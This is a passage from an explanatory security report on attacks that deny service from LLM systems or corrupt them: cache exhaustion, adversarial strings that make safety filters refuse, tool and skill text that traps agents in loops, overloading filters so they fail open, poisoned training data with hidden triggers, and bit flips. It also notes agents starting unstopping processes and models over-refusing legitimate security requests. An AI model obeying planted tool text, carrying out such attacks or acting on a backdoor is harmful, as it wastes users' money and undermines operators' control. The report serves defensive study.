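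Wang and colleagues designed an attack called *Fill and Squeeze* based on these rules. The attacker sends prompts with long replies until the cache is nearly full, then switches to cheaper ones that repeatedly push it over the limit. The attacker can estimate how full the cache is from the pauses between tokens in their own replies, which get longer as it fills. With plain-language prompts, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on Google's Gemma 3 12B. At typical prices, the attacker's tokens would have cost less than a dollar per run.

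The attack needs both long and short prompts. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, the full attack produced an average wait of 12 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for long prompts alone. Short prompts alone never filled the cache and had no effect, although the attacker sent 17 times as many requests and spent more money.

The same experiments undermine the claim that attacks on the model are "largely ineffective". Once the cache was under pressure, existing attacks that only lengthen replies also did serious damage. ExtendAttack, for example, raised the average wait on a small DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13 seconds. The attacks did even more damage on SGLang, another inference server, because it sets aside room for up to 4,096 future tokens whenever it admits a request and so stops accepting new ones sooner. With Gemma 3 12B on SGLang, even Engorgio, which had no effect on vLLM, produced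 a wait of 201 seconds, close to the 212 seconds from Fill and Squeeze. LoopLLM, another attack, produced a wait of 267 seconds.

The disagreement is mostly about how much spare memory and computing power the server had. Continuous batching keeps a long reply from delaying other users until either runs out, and then they all wait. The model matters as well as the scheduler, because Fill and Squeeze needs replies long enough to fill the cache. The attack failed against Llama-3.1-8B, which tended to stop early and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt and reply together. The average wait was 127 milliseconds, slightly less than without an attack.

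Chatter's results on a live server are consistent with this. Miao and colleagues ran a simulation with vLLM on a single Nvidia A800 in which a tenth of the requests were malicious. The average number of requests running at once rose from 2.2 to 17.4, but the cache was only 17% full. The wait for a first token rose from 22 milliseconds to 40, a difference nobody would notice. Users would be more likely to notice text appearing more slowly. In a similar test, its speed fell from about 80 tokens a second to below 60.

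It is uncertain how well these attacks would work on a large commercial service, and neither Li's team nor Wang's attacked one. Larger systems are harder to attack: when Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight GPUs, an attack of fixed strength no longer worked, though an attacker could respond by spending more. Busy periods help the attacker because ordinary users have already filled much of the cache, which reduced the cost of the attack by 40% in a simulation based on real traffic records.

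Fill and Squeeze also becomes less precise outside the laboratory. To estimate cache use, the attacker has to train a program on a similar machine running the same type of model. This program identified the level of cache use correctly 87% of the time in the laboratory and 77% of the time on a commercial deployment, which Wang and colleagues observed but did not attack. Accuracy fell to 68% when a gateway divided the requests between two copies of the model. If the provider sends text in larger chunks instead of token by token, the attacker can no longer learn much from the pauses and has to guess.

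### Defences, and the people who need long answers

An operator can easily stop these attacks by blocking every difficult question, but this also blocks legitimate users. It is harder to tell attackers from legitimate users, or to limit the damage without telling them apart. Miao and colleagues tested several defences against the black-box version of Chatter in the simulation where a tenth of requests were malicious. They gave the attacker 20 accounts and five internet addresses.

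| Defence | Requests running at once | Cache in use |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens per reply | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Per-user limits (20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute) | 16.4 | 16.3% |
| Address blocking, attacker uses one address | 7.4 | 7.6% |
| Address blocking, attacker rotates addresses | 19.3 | 18.7% |
| Detection of repetitive text | 9.1 | 9.2% |
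| Detection of excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% |

The output cap is simple and among the most effective of these, but it can fail users with hard problems. If a reasoning model reaches the cap while it is still working, the user gets no answer and may have to pay for the tokens anyway. A cap of 8,192 tokens is about twice what QwQ-32B used on average for multiple-choice maths questions, so most would fit, but the hardest might not. A lower cap would protect a small server better but fail more users. On the gaming cards Li and colleagues used, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. A cap of 128 tokens did work, but that is only about enough for a paragraph.

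An operator can instead ask the model to be brief. Miao and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction to reason concisely. On R1-7B, these shortened replies to the white-box Chatter attack from 13,346 tokens to 7,809 and 5,088. But they also reduced accuracy on the attacked questions from 70% to 25% and 35%, so users were more likely to get a wrong answer or no answer.

Per-user budgets did almost nothing. The simulated service received a request every two to four seconds, or about 20 a minute, of which two were malicious. Spread over 20 accounts, that is one malicious request per account every ten minutes, far below the limit of 20 a minute. The token limit is not much better, since 20 accounts together are allowed 200,000 tokens a minute, more than the server in the opening example can produce. Wang and colleagues suggest a quota on cache memory for each person or company, but it works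 only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same one.

The simulation's blocking rule shuts out a sender for ten minutes after three replies in a row from the model of more than 5,000 tokens each. An honest student who asks a reasoning model three hard questions could plausibly trigger it. The simulation would not have revealed this, because its legitimate traffic was lightweight requests from 200 accounts.

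Fair scheduling doesn't require the operator to identify anyone. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a turn of, for example, 1,024 tokens, then pauses it and sends it to the back of the queue. This kept the service on the Ascend processors running during an attack by a single user. A 500-token reply finishes in one turn, so the user notices no interruption. A 10,000-token reply goes to the back of the queue nine times. If each wait lasts ten seconds, the user waits an extra 90 seconds, which is better than getting a truncated answer. When several attackers acted at once, however, the queue grew long and everybody had to wait.

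Wang and colleagues discuss changes aimed at the cache, but leave a proper test of them to future work. A scheduler could let small requests go ahead of a large one that does not fit. This would remove most of the blocking that Fill and Squeeze relies on, but replies already in progress would still hold memory and slow down every token. The scheduler could also evict whichever request uses the most memory, instead of the newest. That would often be the attacker's request, but it would just as often belong to someone who had submitted a long document.

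Detection would be the best solution if it were accurate, because it would not affect legitimate users. A filter on incoming prompts can flag text that a language model rates as highly improbable, which catches the gibberish that Engorgio tends to produce but not requests in ordinary language. Filters on the output look for loops, but ThinkTrap's replies repeat ideas more than exact words. In Li and colleagues' test, a detector that counted repeated four-token sequences only delayed the server's collapse until it had received several tens of malicious prompts. The detector also slowed the service from the start, because it had to check every reply. Miao and colleagues' detector of excessive reasoning did better, but it uses another language model to read each completed chain of reasoning, so it flags a reply only after the server has done that computation. It reduces the load later, when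 an account with three flagged replies is banned for ten minutes.

None of these comparisons includes a false positive rate. In their slides, Li and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive detection might cut off legitimate long answers, but they did not measure how often. A rate calculated over all traffic would be misleading because most requests are short and were never at risk of being cut off. Suppose 2% of honest requests need long reasoning. A detector that wrongly stops a quarter of them, and no other honest requests, would have a false positive rate of only 0.5%.

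## Blocking users through the safety filter, the tool loop or the bill

An attacker can also deny service while the servers have spare capacity. The attacker could make a safety filter reject everything the victim sends, use a malicious tool to keep an AI agent busy with needless steps, or use up the victim's budget.

### False alarms from a safety filter

Many services run a *safety filter*, often a separate model that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model sees it. Some attacks make the filter reject harmless requests, which is the reverse of a jailbreak.

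Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on models that are now old. In their scenario, the attacker adds a short string to the victim's *prompt template*, the fixed text that an app puts around the user's input. The attacker might exploit a software flaw to edit the template, or trick people into downloading a doctored one. The app then sends the string with every request.

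To find a string that makes the filter block harmless requests, a program starts with an openly harmful request, which the filter tends to reject even when harmless text surrounds it. The program swaps and deletes tokens, keeping versions that are shorter and less like the original in meaning but still block a varied set of harmless requests. With white-box access to Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta publishes, strings of about 30 characters blocked 97.4% of harmless requests, even when the program could use only English words. These requests included general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. The attack worked less well on long requests and when the string appeared at a random position instead of at the end.

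GPT-4o was much harder to fool. Strings found on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o, and a black-box search on GPT-4o itself blocked 15.5% at best. GPT-4o's hidden weights cannot fully explain this resistance, because a black-box search on Llama Guard 3 still blocked about 85%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but it is not a reasoning model in the usual sense, so the cause is unclear.

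An attacker who can edit the victim's template could also just break the app, but that would be repaired quickly. The string's advantage is that the refusal it causes looks like a policy decision.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that does not require breaking in. The attacker slightly alters ordinary photographs so that a filter classifies them as violent or sexual, then posts them online and waits for other people to use them. On four open filters, the attack succeeded in 75.6% to 85.9% of tests, even though the attacker did not know what the user would ask about the picture. Compressing the image again gave little protection. However, photographs made for one filter fooled another less than 4% of the time, so the attacker has to know which filter the service uses and have a copy of it.

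*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that the team first removed the images and prompts that already caused false alarms, so these figures don't measure how often filters reject harmless images without an attack. Ordinary false alarms can be a serious problem too. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI software, summarises research in which three models from 2024 refused legitimate requests from security staff because the requests contained words such as "exploit". Explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely.

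The filter would appear to be working properly on the operator's monitoring page. A refusal is a fast, well-formed reply, so uptime and response times look normal. The main model never runs on the blocked requests, so GPU load may even fall. An automatic check that sends a test prompt still gets an answer, because the prompt does not contain the string. Blocked requests rise, but that normally means the filter is stopping abuse.

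The rise may also be too small to notice. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and blocks 1% of them. A customer who sends 200 requests would normally have two blocked. If an attack blocks 97% of that customer's requests, or 194, the service's total of blocked requests only goes from 10,000 to 10,192.

The operator therefore has to look at each customer's refusals separately. The clearest sign of an attack is that one customer's requests on unrelated subjects all start to fail, but pass when a piece of text they share is removed. To check this, the operator must store and read blocked requests, some of them private. Once staff find the shared text, they can easily delete it. Exempting the customer from the filter would be quicker, but would let harmful requests through, and an abuser could fake an attack to get the exemption. Changing the filter for everyone can be worse. Two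 of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejecting more than 10% of ordinary ones.

### Tools that keep an agent working

An *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a search, and reads the result before choosing the next. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside developers offer tools on their own servers. The model learns how to use a tool from the tool's description and output, so whoever runs the server can influence what the agent does next.

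In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned benign tool servers into wasteful ones by changing only this text. When the agent calls the tool, the server replies that the job has advanced one stage and needs another call. Each call must include a long, useless list, which the model has to write out token by token. If the model shortens the list, the server requests it again. After a set number of stages, the server returns the real result and the agent gives the user a correct answer. Every step is a valid call to a tool the user wanted, and the server's replies give a plausible reason to continue.

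A cap on reply length does not prevent this, because the model writes a new reply for each call. With a cap of 16,384 tokens and six calls, an agent can still write about 98,000 tokens.

The largest increase was on Mistral Large, where the average task went from 87 output tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as many. At $4 per million output tokens, 10,000 such tasks would cost about $2,290 instead of $3.48. The smallest increase was 65.5 times, on Seed-32B. That attack used more tokens (85,037), but the multiplier was smaller because the model normally wrote much more. The multiplier depends heavily on how many tokens the task normally uses. Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack always used between 57,000 and 91,000 tokens.

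The agent completed the task and fell for the attack in 76% to 96% of cases, while agents with honest servers completed it in 84% to 100%. The experiments used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool, so results may differ for agents in real use. The attack also affected the servers, where other work slowed by about half when 25 queries ran at once.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two models that judge whether an agent's actions are safe, and a prompt asking the agent to check itself. Each flagged less than 3% of the attacks. This is unsurprising, since these checks mostly look for harmful or off-topic content and the agent was doing what the tool asked. Limits on tokens and calls reduced the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limits allowed.

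An attacker still has to get the tool installed. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes a similar attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The attack uses a *skill*, which is a package of instructions and code that an agent can load. The attacker could publish the skill in OpenClaw's marketplace, tamper with software that a legitimate skill depends on, or trick the agent into writing the skill.

Publishing malicious skills has proved easy. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts by 5 February 2026. A publisher needed only an account more than a week old and one text file. Those skills stole passwords and other secrets, but a skill that wasted tokens could have reached users in the same way.

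Agents also waste tokens without an attacker. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email and files got into long, pointless conversations, and harmless requests led them to start background processes with no stopping condition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) treats endless loops as a design fault in which the model's output can keep a costly process running without a firm limit to end it.

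The simplest loops are easy to detect. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as the same call repeated with the same arguments and result. The malicious server avoids this pattern because the stage number changes with each call. It can also stay within a step limit. LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, stops after 25 steps by default, according to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026). Even if each call takes two steps, one for the model and one for the tool, six calls take only 12.

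A better signal is the number of tokens the agent uses on a finished task, compared with the same task through another tool or an earlier version of this one. A lookup that goes from 87 tokens to 57,000 deserves investigation. But a new tool has no history, and a legitimate tool that processes a large file in parts also reports progress and needs more calls. If the operator stops the agent too early, the user pays for unfinished work and may have a half-completed job, such as a flight booked without the hotel. Repetition alone is a poor reason to stop the agent, since *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found repeated steps in successful runs too.

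### Running up the bill

*Denial of wallet* is an attack that runs up the victim's usage charges until the victim cannot or will not pay. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, includes it under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* in its widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers any application that lets people use a model excessively and without control, so it also includes ordinary overload and copying a model by collecting its answers. Copying a model harms its owner but does not in itself deny service to anyone.

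Suppose a shop's help chatbot runs on a rented model with a spending cap of $500 a month. Customers have 1,500 conversations a day at one cent each, so a 30-day month costs $450. An attacker then starts 500 conversations a day that cost 20 cents each because the answers are long. Daily spending rises from $15 to $115, and the account reaches its cap on the fifth day. The chatbot is offline for the rest of the month. The attacker starts only about one conversation every three minutes, far below any usual request limit.

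Without the cap, the chatbot would keep working and the shop would owe $3,450, so the cap turns a financial loss into an outage. If the shop split the cap into daily allowances of $16.67, the attack would use up each one in about three and a half hours, and the chatbot would still be offline for about 85% of the month. But staff would find out on the first day instead of the fifth, and some customers would get help every day.

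A real rush of customers also increases spending, but it usually brings more page visits and orders. An attack is more likely if the bill rises without them and many conversations are unusually long. The shop could limit each visitor to five cents' worth of tokens. If the attacker kept using 500 visitor identities a day, spending would fall to $40 a day and the budget would last 12 or 13 days. However, the limit might cut off a customer halfway through a complicated return, and the attacker can still add identities. Requiring visitors to sign in makes identities harder to create, but some customers will leave rather than sign in.

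OWASP recommends setting quotas for each user, monitoring for unusual consumption, and designing applications so that part of the service keeps working under heavy load. If the shop is spending faster than planned, it might switch to a cheaper model or prewritten answers, so that customers still get some help, though of lower quality.

Theft can empty an account in the same way. An application identifies itself to the model company with a secret string called an *API key*, and anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. The skills that investigators found in OpenClaw's marketplace collected such keys. A thief usually wants the model's answers or money from reselling access, and the outage is a side effect. Some thieves may intend to exhaust the budget, but the owner couldn't tell that from the bill.

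The shop can distinguish a stolen key from an attack through its chatbot by comparing the model company's usage records with its own logs. Conversations with the chatbot appear in both. If the model company charges for requests that the shop's server never sent, somebody else probably has the key. Cancelling the key ends the theft, but every program that uses it stops working until staff install a new one. Changing the key doesn't stop a denial-of-wallet attack, because the chatbot would use the new key and the shop would still pay for the attacker's conversations.

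### When the safety filter gives no verdict

A string or an altered photograph can make a filter return the wrong verdict. A filter can also crash or time out before it returns any verdict, so the operator has to decide in advance whether it should then *fail open* and let the request through, or *fail closed* and block it.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can force this choice. The team studied filters in which a language model checks each action an agent proposes. Text planted in a web page made the filter's analysis run far longer than normal. The team then gave an agent ten shopping tasks on a test site and limited each check to 30 seconds.

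Without an attack, the agent completed five of the ten tasks. Under attack, when the filter failed open and allowed actions whose checks had timed out, the agent completed six tasks, but 17 checks timed out. In one task, it entered payment details and placed an order although 10 checks over its 11 steps had timed out. When the filter failed closed and blocked such actions instead, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance, but the time limit clearly caused the unchecked payment and the blocked actions.

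The user had asked for that purchase, so nobody lost any money. But the same web page could exhaust the filter and also instruct the agent to do something harmful. In another experiment, with several agents working together, an overloaded filter passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. Failing closed prevents this, but it lets an attacker deny service by overloading the filter.

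A stronger filter may not solve the problem. *From Shield to Target* argues that more capable models follow the planted text more faithfully and so reason for even longer, but its results are mixed. On the shopping site, the same text made checks by GPT-4o-mini take 27.6 times as long, but checks by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took only 6.9 times as long.

As with OverThink, the operator can look for the cause by comparing checks run with and without a suspicious page. Blocking the page does little harm if the agent doesn't need it, but a shopping agent has to use the shop's own site.

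The best policy probably depends on the action. If the agent is only opening another product page, failing open risks relatively little. Payments and file deletions are hard to undo, so the filter should fail closed for those. Part of the service then keeps working, although an attacker who wants to stop purchases still succeeds. The operator could ask a person to approve the blocked payments, which works for a few a day but not for thousands. Fixed rules, such as a maximum price per order, take almost no time to check and are much harder to exhaust in this way, but they cannot determine whether the user wanted the item.

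## Hidden changes that make a model unusable

An attacker who can alter a model may do so to deny service. The model might answer normally until a certain phrase appears in a prompt, then produce nonsense. Or a single changed bit in memory might keep it from ever ending a reply. A model with a trigger phrase loses its integrity during training but stays available until the phrase appears in its input, which could be years later. The attacker doesn't have to type the phrase. Anthropic gives the example of someone who embeds it in websites, so that a model becomes unusable whenever it retrieves one of those pages.

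### Gibberish after a trigger

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what were then the largest experiments on poisoning pre-training data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short marker string) and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents should learn to produce random text after the trigger.

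The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing, but they also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

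To measure success, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Continuations without the trigger mostly stayed below 50. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

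Models of every size reliably learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. The last column gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Increase in perplexity at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
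| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

With 250 documents, the effect was only roughly the same at every size, because the smallest model learned the backdoor later and less strongly. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460.

The most likely explanation is that a model has to be trained on the trigger and the gibberish together a certain number of times. The backdoor appeared after a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text lay between them. Clean text does little to weaken the association, presumably because it almost never contains the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean data they are trained on. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate training steps containing poisoned examples matters too, because the examples worked less well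 when many fell into the same step.

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to implant, because the model only has to stop making sense. It is also easy for a user to notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant.

The team also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives fine-tuning into an assistant. They did test this for a different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut that backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training cut it to close to zero in Pythia, an open model. But those examples targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, which a developer unaware of the backdoor would not know to do. Souly and colleagues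 cite a 2024 experiment in which gibberish backdoors survived ordinary assistant training in models of up to 7 billion weights.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) implanted a harmful behaviour that survived training on clean data, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned a pre-training dataset of 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run the attacker's program. With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the data) and a company name in a folder path as the trigger, the largest agent (4 billion weights) ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%.

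With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents would rarely produce this behaviour. Model size also mattered more than it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The folder-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest agent and 51.9% for the middle one. All three agents were trained on the same amount of text, whereas Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data, which may have hidden a similar effect of size.

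### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens would need about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If 250 documents are enough, a larger dataset gives no protection, and it gives the attacker more places to publish.

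Fine-tuning experiments also favour the absolute number. Souly and colleagues implanted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Here n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. (They warn that other formulas might fit about as well.)

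*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to implant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of the claim than the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it varied a hundredfold.

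The required number still varies widely across attacks, and was about ten times as high for the hidden tool calls as for the German backdoor. It also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues raised this rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 90 to 20. The order of the data matters too. In another model, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones removed the backdoor almost entirely.

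Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself. Even so, a fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written in reply to prompts with other names. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts with the chosen name and to none of the others.

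Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model has no reason to connect German with the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name supply the contrast. They express this in a simplified model, in which the student learns a fraction L of the behaviour:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant a represents how strongly training resists a change tied to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists a change tied to the name. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed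 0.25, no matter how much clean data is added.

Under this formula, the number of poisoned examples sets a ceiling on the backdoor's strength, and matching clean data brings the model closer to that ceiling. This could reconcile the two sets of results. Souly and colleagues always had plenty of clean text in their pre-training data, so their models may already have been near the ceiling, where only the number of poisoned examples matters. The formula is a hypothesis, though, and it leaves out a limit that Clarke and colleagues observed. Once a training step contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

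The share of training data that is corrupted does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse for everyone, without a trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises as random corruption replaces more of its training data, and finds that the rise approximately follows a power of the corrupted share. A larger clean dataset therefore protects against general damage by lowering that share. A developer would also probably notice such damage in ordinary tests before release.

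Even if an attack needs only a few documents, the attacker has to get them into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections as a route and developed a way to estimate how much planted text remains after web crawling and data cleaning. They consider the route feasible, but an attacker would have to post enough to make up for the text that is lost. If one comment in 100 survived, an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to post 25,000. Pages of random tokens would probably be removed more often than most text, since filters for low-quality text target them.

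### Fine-tuning a model not to stop

A poisoned model can also become unusable by writing too much. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* that plain requests for endless text mostly failed. They suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data, so they fine-tuned GPT-4o, now an old model, through OpenAI's public service for less than a dollar. Nine of the ten training examples were ordinary, and the other was a request to repeat a word, with an answer that filled the maximum of 16,384 tokens.

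The fine-tuned model then produced 16,384 tokens in response to each of 100 test requests for repetition, regardless of the number of repetitions requested. A model fine-tuned on ten ordinary examples averaged 489 tokens. On two sets of ordinary questions, the poisoned model's quality scores were unchanged and its answers were about as long as before. Other kinds of poisoned examples worked less well. With a long article as the poisoned example, answers averaged only 1,433 tokens, even when the test request was the same as the training request.

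One example in ten is 10% of the data, and the model went through it all five times, so the result doesn't show that one example would be enough in a large dataset. The attacker also has to get other people to use the model.

Someone who publishes a model for download has more control. Gao and colleagues removed the end marker from training answers that followed a secret trigger, so the model never learned to stop after the trigger. They also tried changing the training objective to penalise the end marker. Either way, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Newer models will write very long answers to some plain requests without any tampering, so the remaining advantage of this attack is that the attacker can choose when it happens.

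### Flipping bits in a running model

A company can check a downloaded checkpoint by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The server then copies the weights into memory to run the model. If an attacker alters that copy, the file on disk stays the same and still passes the check.

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. If a program activates one row over and over, cells in the neighbouring rows lose charge and some bits flip. This is called *Rowhammer*. The chip regularly restores the charge in every row (at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many GPUs), so the attacker has to flip the bits before the next refresh. Chips also track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also activating many decoy rows, which overloads the chip's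 small tracking table.

Flipping a single bit can make a weight large enough to swamp the other numbers in the calculation. In a common 16-bit format, 0.5 becomes 32,768 if the highest bit of its exponent flips. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on an Nvidia GPU, the A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attack reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by altering their weights in the card's memory.

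The attacker needs no administrator rights but must be able to run a program on the same GPU, for example as another customer who takes turns using it. Hitting a particular weight is also hard, because the attacker has to get the victim's data placed on one of the few memory cells that flip. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPUHammer attack produced about 16 flips per gigabyte.

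*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for bit flips that make a model write without stopping. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The end marker's score depends on its own row of weights, so BitHydra changes only that row. This makes the end marker less likely, but the ratio between the probabilities of any two other tokens, i and j, is still e^(score of i − score of j). The model's choice of words is therefore unaffected up to the point where the reply should have ended.

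A program chooses the bits by estimating which flips in that row would most reduce the end marker's probability. It tries the best candidates, keeps the one that lengthens replies most, and repeats. On ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, one to four flips were enough. On Llama 3 8B, a single flip made every test prompt run to the maximum length. Unlike the prompts that exhaust a server, this attack affects all users of that copy of the model, and the users, rather than the attacker, pay for the extra tokens.

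Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, shares a machine with it and can flip exactly the right bits. The last assumption was hard to meet in 2025, because the end marker's row of weights takes up only 4 kilobytes in a model that uses 4,096 one-byte numbers for each token. But GPU attacks have improved quickly. Lin and colleagues activated the memory rows next to their target far more often than the decoys, and got about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, or roughly one every 9 kilobytes.

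The main defence Nvidia recommends is *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards it appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in such a group flips, the hardware repairs it, which would defeat BitHydra's single flip. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but cannot repair it, so it stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card. If three or more flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

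Lin and colleagues tested 16 memory banks on four GPUs with error correction off. They found 387 places where two bits flipped in the same group and two places where three did. When they turned error correction on, their A6000 crashed about once an hour. They say recovery takes up to 20 minutes on cloud systems. If each recovery takes that long and the attacker resumes immediately, the GPU is offline a quarter of the time. After 512 such errors, or nine in one bank, the card flags itself as faulty and due for replacement.

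Error-correcting memory therefore turns most attempts at a hidden change into an obvious outage. It doesn't fully protect integrity, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double error. Lin and colleagues used corrupted data in that interval to gain administrator rights, which would let an attacker alter almost anything. They tested only workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, so the rates may be very different on the largest data-centre GPUs, which use a different type of memory.

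### When an operator would notice

A gibberish backdoor is very hard to notice before somebody uses the trigger. On standard tests, a Pythia model with the German backdoor scored within about one percentage point of the clean original. The developer might find the poisoned documents by searching the training data for passages that turn into random text, but a company that downloads the model usually can't do that search.

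Nvidia's GPUs count the single-bit errors they correct, but only when error correction is on. A sudden rise in the count may reveal an attacker who is flipping bits but has not yet managed to flip two in one group. It may also mean that the memory is wearing out.

Once the trigger appears, the user sees nonsense immediately, but the operator may not notice because the reply arrives at normal speed and without an error code. Endless replies are easier for the operator to detect, since token use and delay both jump. If a flipped bit is the cause, replies to even trivial questions run to the length limit on one machine, while other copies of the same model answer normally. A moderate loss of accuracy is the hardest of these effects to notice, and might go undetected unless someone re-ran a standard test.

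Engineers can investigate a gibberish reply by sending the same prompt again. A backdoor in the weights should produce gibberish each time, so they can remove half the prompt, check whether the fault remains, and repeat. For a short trigger in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this takes little more than ten rounds. They can then block the trigger while they look for a clean model. They still wouldn't know whether somebody had planted the trigger or it came from a damaged web page that entered the training data by accident.

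A flipped bit leaves less to investigate. Engineers would naturally restart a malfunctioning server, which usually fixes the problem by reloading the correct weights from disk but also erases the only altered copy. To find out what happened, they would have to save the weights from memory before restarting and compare them with the file on disk, while users wait for the service to come back.

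## Backdoors: normal behaviour until a condition is met

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish becomes obvious the first time somebody uses the trigger. Other backdoors make a model do something that benefits the attacker, such as copying a password while it fixes a program, and the user may never find out.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, define a backdoor by comparing the altered model with the clean one. If f is the clean model and g is the altered one, the attacker wants

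g(x) ≈ f(x)

g(τ(x)) = π(y)

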